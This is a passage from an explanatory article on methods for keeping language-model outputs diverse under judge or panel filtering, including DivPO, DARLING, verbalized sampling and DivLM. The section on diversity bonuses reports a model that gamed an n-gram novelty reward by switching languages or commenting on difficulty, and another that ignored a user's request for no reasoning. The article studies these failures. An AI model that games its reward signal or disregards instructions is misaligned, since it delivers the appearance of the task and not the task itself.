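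The same judge labelled the training data and scored the results, but it did so for every pool, so the comparison between pools is fair. However, the judge checked for one value at a time. The experiment shows that a model can learn a minority taste if the pool includes it, but it does not show what happens when a panel outvotes that taste.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the same kind of sampling to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which provides the separate votes that pairwise calibration and similar methods need.

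A more varied pool can even make the winner more predictable. In the 60/30/10 example, a judge that always scores conventional answers highest picks something else only when none of the four candidates is conventional, which happens 2.6% of the time. If the developer ensures that every pool contains all three kinds, a conventional answer always wins. Varying the pool therefore helps most when the panel keeps several answers, or when different judges' favourites can win.

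### Asking for a list, or asking another model

Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose verbalized sampling as a remedy for the effects of typicality bias. The user prompts the model for several answers and a probability for each. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, and the program draws one joke according to those probabilities. The method requires no training, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues report that in creative writing it produces 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as direct prompting.

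Some of the benefit may come simply from asking for a list. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared prompts that asked for one answer, for two, or for as many as possible, and the request for a full list gave the most varied sets. They measure what they call diversity coverage. For $B$ answers, this adds up the quality scores $q(a)$ of the distinct ones and divides by the highest possible total:

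$$\frac{\sum_{a\,\in\,\text{distinct}} q(a)}{B\,q_{\max}}$$

With 50 answers per prompt, the best single model scored 23.8% when it listed answers and 18.5% when it gave them one at a time. The listed answers were worse on average, and their quality declined further down the list. A strict panel would probably reject more of the later answers.

Liu, Xu and colleagues also trained a router, a program that predicts which of 18 open models will give the best set of answers to a prompt. On real chat prompts, it raised coverage from 23.8% to 26.3%, while a perfect choice of model for every prompt would reach 33.0%. Using the router took two to three times as long as the best single model, mainly because it often chose larger models. On a second dataset, the same router's gain wasn't statistically significant, but splitting the answers between its top two choices helped.

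Routing gave users fewer distinct answers than the best single model, but better ones as measured by a single reward model. The router's choices gave 38.1 distinct answers out of 50, with an average quality score of 3.6. The best single model, with only a billion parameters, gave 42.6 distinct answers with an average score of 3.0.

### Writers who don't see each other's revisions

Developers sometimes have several copies of a model improve one another's drafts before any judge sees them. Discussion can make the drafts more alike, so *LLM Review* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) limits what each copy sees. Three copies of a model, given different personas, each write a short science-fiction story and criticise the others' first drafts. Each copy then revises its own story without seeing the others' revisions.

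GPT-4o scored the stories from 0 to 5 on five qualities. With a small Llama model as the writer, the average score was 4.00 for this method, 3.84 for open discussion and 3.54 for a single writer. This method used about nine times as much computing as a single writer. Nine students gave its stories similar scores, but they didn't rate the other methods' stories, so their scores can't confirm the ranking.

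The evidence on variety is weaker. Li, Song and colleagues measured novelty by comparing each story with 1,003 classic science-fiction novels. Their method scored 0.441 on semantic novelty and open discussion scored 0.435, a difference smaller than the reported variation in either score. They didn't compare the three writers' stories with one another. All three could differ from the classics in the same way, so the experiment doesn't show that hiding revisions keeps the candidate pool varied.

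### Choosing a rarer answer that is good enough

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes DivPO, a method that changes which pairs of answers a model learns from. Ordinary DPO often contrasts the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. DivPO uses a margin $\rho$, set as a percentage of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The preferred answer is the most unusual one within that margin of the top score, and the rejected answer is the most ordinary one within that margin of the bottom score. How unusual an answer is can be measured by the model's own probability of producing it.

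In the Mother's Day example, the panel's mean scores run from 1.7 to 7.7, a gap of 6 points. At $\rho=10\%$, an answer needs about 7.1 to qualify, and only flowers and the handwritten letter do. Raising $\rho$ to 30% leaves the scores unchanged but lets the pottery lesson qualify with its 6.0. If it is the rarest of the three, it becomes the preferred answer in training, and the wrong Father's Day answer is still the rejected one.

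Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to invent people with a name, a birthplace and a job. The name was "Astrid" more than 10% of the time. Before training, the number of different values, averaged over the three details, was 24% of the number of valid answers. It fell to 9% with DPO on newly sampled answers and rose to 54% with DivPO, at about the same quality score. When the model listed five words for a story with a given title, DivPO at $\rho=30\%$ produced 74.6% more variety in vocabulary than DPO, with a 6.4% lower quality score.

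### Rewarding difference as well as quality

DARLING builds variety into the reward. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, train a classifier on human judgments of whether two answers are essentially the same. They then multiply an answer's quality score by the share of the other answers in its group that differ from it:

$$r_i^{\text{new}} = r_i \cdot \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} d(y_i,y_j)$$

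Here $d$ is 1 if the two answers differ in meaning and 0 if they don't. Suppose the Mother's Day pool contains eight answers: four suggest flowers, two a letter, one a pottery lesson, and one misreads the holiday. The table uses the panel's mean scores as the quality scores. As in DARLING, the advantages leave out the usual division by the standard deviation.

| Answer | Share of the others that differ | Advantage from quality alone | Advantage with DARLING |
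|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers (4) | 4/7 | +1.0 | −0.3 |
| Letter (2) | 6/7 | +0.7 | +1.6 |
| Pottery lesson (1) | 7/7 | −0.6 | +1.3 |
| Father's Day (1) | 7/7 | −5.0 | −3.1 |

Training now encourages the pottery lesson, which it previously discouraged, and slightly discourages flowers until they become less common. The mistake is also unique, but it still gets the worst result because its quality score is low.

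Li, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 real chat prompts, with a single reward model for quality. The table shows how many distinct answers the model gave per prompt on a novelty test and how often, after adjusting for length, GPT-4o preferred the model's answers on a general test.

| Training | Distinct answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% |
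| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 2.28 | 52.6% |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |

Dropping the division from GRPO, with no other change, produces about half of DARLING's lead over GRPO in win rate, but nearly all of DARLING's lead in variety depends on the new reward. On a separate set of hard prompts, DARLING's win rate was slightly lower than GRPO's (31.1% compared with 33.9%), though the error ranges overlap. On competition mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with DARLING had a success rate 3.5 percentage points higher than one trained with GRPO on a single attempt, and 7.6 points higher within 128 attempts.

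Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, apply a similar idea to methods of solving a problem. A larger model groups the attempts by strategy, and each attempt's usual advantage $z_i$ is divided by a power of its group's size $f_i$:

$$A_i = \frac{z_i}{f_i^{\alpha}}$$

Suppose six of eight attempts are correct, five of them by the same method. Ordinary GRPO gives each correct attempt an advantage of +0.58. With $\alpha=1$, the attempt with the rare method keeps +0.58, while the other five get +0.12 each, so both methods receive about the same total advantage. The formula also reduces the penalty for wrong attempts that share a common method. A failed attempt with a rare method is therefore penalized more, which could discourage unusual methods that are hard to get right.

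On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, Hu and colleagues averaged the chance of solving a problem over budgets of 1 to 64 attempts. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average was 13.1% before training, 11.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 16.0% with their method. The gain on medical cases was small, from 56.0% to 56.4%. They also counted how many known human methods the model trained with their method found on 20 hard problems. It found more than the untrained model on four problems and the same number on the other 16, but they did not compare it with ordinary reinforcement learning. Their method needs extra computation because a separate model groups the attempts. That model had 72 billion parameters when the model being trained had 7 billion, and it can group attempts wrongly.

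### A bonus only above the bar

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, withhold any reward for variety until a story is good enough. Their October 2026 method, DivLM, gives a story the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{quality}} & \text{if } R_{\text{quality}} < \tau\\ R_{\text{quality}}+R_{\text{diversity}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The quality score depends on three checks: whether the story follows the prompt, is complete, and contains no comments about itself. With the threshold $\tau$ at two thirds, a story must pass at least two. The diversity score is higher when ten stories are spread evenly across genres, tones and styles and don't reuse characters or places. DARLING's multiplication always gives an unusual answer more credit than a common one of the same quality, even if both are bad, whereas DivLM gives no credit for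 diversity to a story below the threshold.

Before this training, the researchers trained the base model on fiction and then restored 60% of the weight changes that taught the original model to follow instructions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average diversity score rose from 0.378 in the original chat model to 0.570 after the fiction training and 0.705 at the end. The share of stories that followed the prompt fell from 99.7% to 98.1%, while the share of complete stories rose from 73% to 99%. Without the fiction training, diversity reached only 0.447, probably because the original chat model's stories had too little variety for the reward to reinforce.

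Human readers rated sets of five stories for variety and gave DivLM 3.9 out of 5, compared with 2.8 and 3.0 for two rival methods. They didn't rate the original model.

Two other methods from autumn 2026 are meant to let developers control variety. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses explicit tokens to select different kinds of answer. *PRISM* (2026), unrelated to the dataset of that name, widens the range of answers that reinforcement learning starts from.

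### Which differences earn the bonus?

A diversity bonus rewards whatever its measure counts as different. When Li, Zhang and colleagues replaced their classifier with a count of four-word sequences that no other answer contained, the model learned to exploit the count. On mathematics problems, it often switched to another language or commented on how hard the problem was, and its single-attempt accuracy fell slightly below that of ordinary GRPO. On chat prompts, the number of distinct answers was 3.59, compared with 5.49 with the classifier.

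Embeddings have a similar weakness. When Solati Dehkordi and Lampos rewarded distance between stories' embeddings, the embeddings ended up as far apart as those of DivLM's stories, but the diversity score was only 0.486. Their own measure has the opposite problem, because it treats an even spread of genres as ideal even when the prompt clearly calls for a ghost story.

Even a good measure of meaning can miss what the user wanted. In one of DARLING's examples, a user asks for a single shop to buy a leather wallet from, without the reasoning. The original Llama 3.3 70B answers "Amazon" four times. After training, it suggests Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, but adds a long justification each time despite the request. ROSA doesn't need a separate definition of difference, because its variety comes from the judges' disagreements.

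### How strict can the panel be?

A strict filter can undo these gains. The closest evidence is a DivPO experiment in which Lanchantin and colleagues varied the margin $\rho$. In it, the original Llama model wrote sets of 16 stories from keywords that the trained models supplied.

| Source of the keywords | Different words per set | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 766 | 0.161 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.164 |
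| DivPO, ρ = 1% | 709 | 0.164 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.163 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.160 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.153 |

At $\rho=10\%$, the stories were more varied than with DPO but less varied than the original model's. At $\rho=1\%$, where an answer has to score almost as high as the winner to qualify, the gain over DPO disappeared.

The same conflict arises when a panel filters a pool of answers that the developer has deliberately varied. Suppose again that each judge accepts 95% of conventional answers and 75% of unusual ones, independently of the other judges. The table shows what share of the answers that pass are unusual.

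| Rule | Pool is 10% unusual | Pool is 50% unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five | 9% | 47% |
| Five judges, unanimous | 3% | 23% |
| Nine judges, unanimous | 1% | 11% |

Real model judges make correlated decisions, so a unanimous panel of them would be somewhat less severe than a panel of independent judges. Varying the pool increases the share of unusual answers left after filtering under every rule. A majority vote keeps nearly all of the increase from the more varied pool, but requiring nine judges to agree brings the share back to about what it was in the original pool.

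The order of the steps matters too. If the developer varies the pool and the panel then picks the top answer, the panel makes the final choice. If the panel instead starts by removing the answers that aren't good enough, the developer can choose for variety among the rest, as Cheng and colleagues did with the programs that passed their tests. This can't recover an unusual answer that the panel wrongly rejected, but it doesn't discard a good answer just because another scored slightly higher.
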